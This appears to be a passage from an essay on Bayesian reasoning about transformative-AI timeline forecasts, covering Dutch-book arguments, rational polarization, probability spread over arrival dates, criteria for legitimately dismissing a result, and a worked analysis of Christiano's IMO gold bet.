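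One reason to follow Bayesian updating is that, according to Dorling, others can systematically make money from anyone who systematically departs from it. Suppose a forecaster gives T a probability of 0.50, and plans to raise it to 0.59 after a quiet year but leave it at 0.50 after a major release. A trader buys a ticket from him that pays $1 if T is true. She buys it for 50 cents and sells it back to him at the end of the year, for 59 cents if the year was quiet or 50 cents if there was a major release. She can therefore gain money but can't lose any.

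The rule applies to slow changes of mind as well as single tests. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst describes Nathan, who has no settled political views and is about to move to a liberal university. Nathan can predict that he is more likely to become liberal than conservative. Someone joining an AI company might predict that their timelines will get shorter. By the standard rule, if newcomers expect to hear good arguments for shorter timelines, they should shorten their timelines now. If they expect to change their minds only because their colleagues have, they shouldn't trust the opinion they end up with.

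In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people can predict how their opinions will move and still be rational, which ordinary Bayesian theory forbids, if they are reasonably unsure which opinions their evidence supports. Forecasters of transformative AI may well be unsure in this way. But a camp that uses this exception has to admit that it doesn't know how confident its evidence entitles it to be, which makes it awkward to rely on a firm 0.9.

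### The best case for holding firm

Most tests of AI progress are weak tests of timelines. T and A together usually only make a result less likely, whereas the formulas assume they rule it out. If a disappointing result is twice as probable when T is false as when it is true, it lowers the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.82. A camp that keeps its view after one such result is responding correctly to the evidence, even if its opponents call it stubborn. Three such results, if independent, would lower the probability to 0.53, though, and a fourth would lower it to 0.36.

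A camp can also have broad evidence for its view. Suppose it started undecided and reached 0.9 through two independent findings, each of which tripled the odds on T. If one of them turns out to be worthless, T falls to 0.75. If the camp had relied on a single finding that multiplied the odds by nine, T would fall back to 0.5. Broad evidence is the best reason to resist a single surprising result, but the findings have to be independent, and five forecasts that all extrapolate from the same benchmark are closer to one finding than to five.

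An opponent can't easily tell by arguing whether a camp has such evidence or is merely confident. In the same tournament that produced the benchmark forecasts, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially move either side. The dispute was about risk, not dates. Both sides may have had good reasons, or they may have disagreed about likelihoods that nobody wrote down. Results on questions that both sides answered in advance are more informative than further debate.

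### Timelines are spread over many dates

Treating T as either true or false also leaves out much of a result's effect. Most forecasters spread their probability for the arrival of transformative AI over many dates, rather than simply believing it will arrive within a few years. A result can shift that probability towards later dates without refuting anything.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2030. Then a disappointing result comes in, one that is more likely the later transformative AI arrives.

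| Arrival of transformative AI | Before the result | Probability of the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 2031 to 2040 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| After 2040 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.31 |

If the middle share is spread evenly over the 2030s, the forecaster's median arrival date moves back five years, to the end of 2035. Someone who counts any arrival by 2040 as a short timeline will say the forecaster has hardly moved, from 0.80 to 0.69, while someone who draws the line at 2030 will see a fall from 0.50 to 0.31. A camp that reports only whether it still believes in "short timelines" can therefore hide a substantial shift.

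When a forecast date passes without arrival, the forecaster can blame little on auxiliary assumptions. Suppose they had put 0.2 on arrival by the end of 2028, and it doesn't happen by then. They must remove that 0.2 and rescale the remaining probabilities, which lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 from 0.50 to 0.375 without any other evidence. They can avoid this only by disputing what counts as transformative.

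### When a dismissal is legitimate

Gershman's account treats "ad hoc" as just a label for auxiliaries with a low prior and a high likelihood, so calling an excuse ad hoc doesn't settle whether it is a bad one. A camp's dismissal of a result is legitimate if it meets these conditions:

- The camp doubted the auxiliary before the result, or has since found evidence against it that would have been just as good had the prediction come true.
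- It applies the same doubt to results that favour it.
- Its replacement for the auxiliary makes the actual result reasonably likely, and was not far-fetched to begin with.
- It still lowers T by as much as its own probabilities require, including any support that T had drawn from the abandoned auxiliary.

The excuse that the coding tools of early 2025 were too weak is fairly plausible. Later evidence suggests that newer tools help more, and weak tools would make a disappointing trial likely. But someone who uses this excuse can't also cite those tools' high benchmark scores as evidence that AI was about to transform programming.

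Most of these conditions are much easier to check if the camp records its judgments before the test. At a minimum, it needs to record the probability of each outcome if T is true and if T is false. Together with the prior, these probabilities determine how much each outcome should change the camp's confidence in T. It also helps to record how probable the camp thinks the auxiliary is if T is true, which excuses it would accept, and what evidence would show that an excuse was wrong.

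In Christiano (2022), *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given at least 16% for gold. Both thought gold unlikely, but it would still be twice as probable on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's. If no AI won gold, the result would favour Christiano's forecast by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

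Christiano also wrote that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance, the expected-posterior rule implies that no gold by 2025 should have lowered his probability to about 23.7%. The figures also imply that he thought gold was twice as likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 (12.8%) as if it wouldn't (6.4%).

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Based on Christiano's own record, his probability should then have been about 40%, unless he had learned something else in the meantime. That figure already took into account his doubts about whether olympiad problems are a good guide to AI in general, so he couldn't lower it for the same doubts once the result was in.
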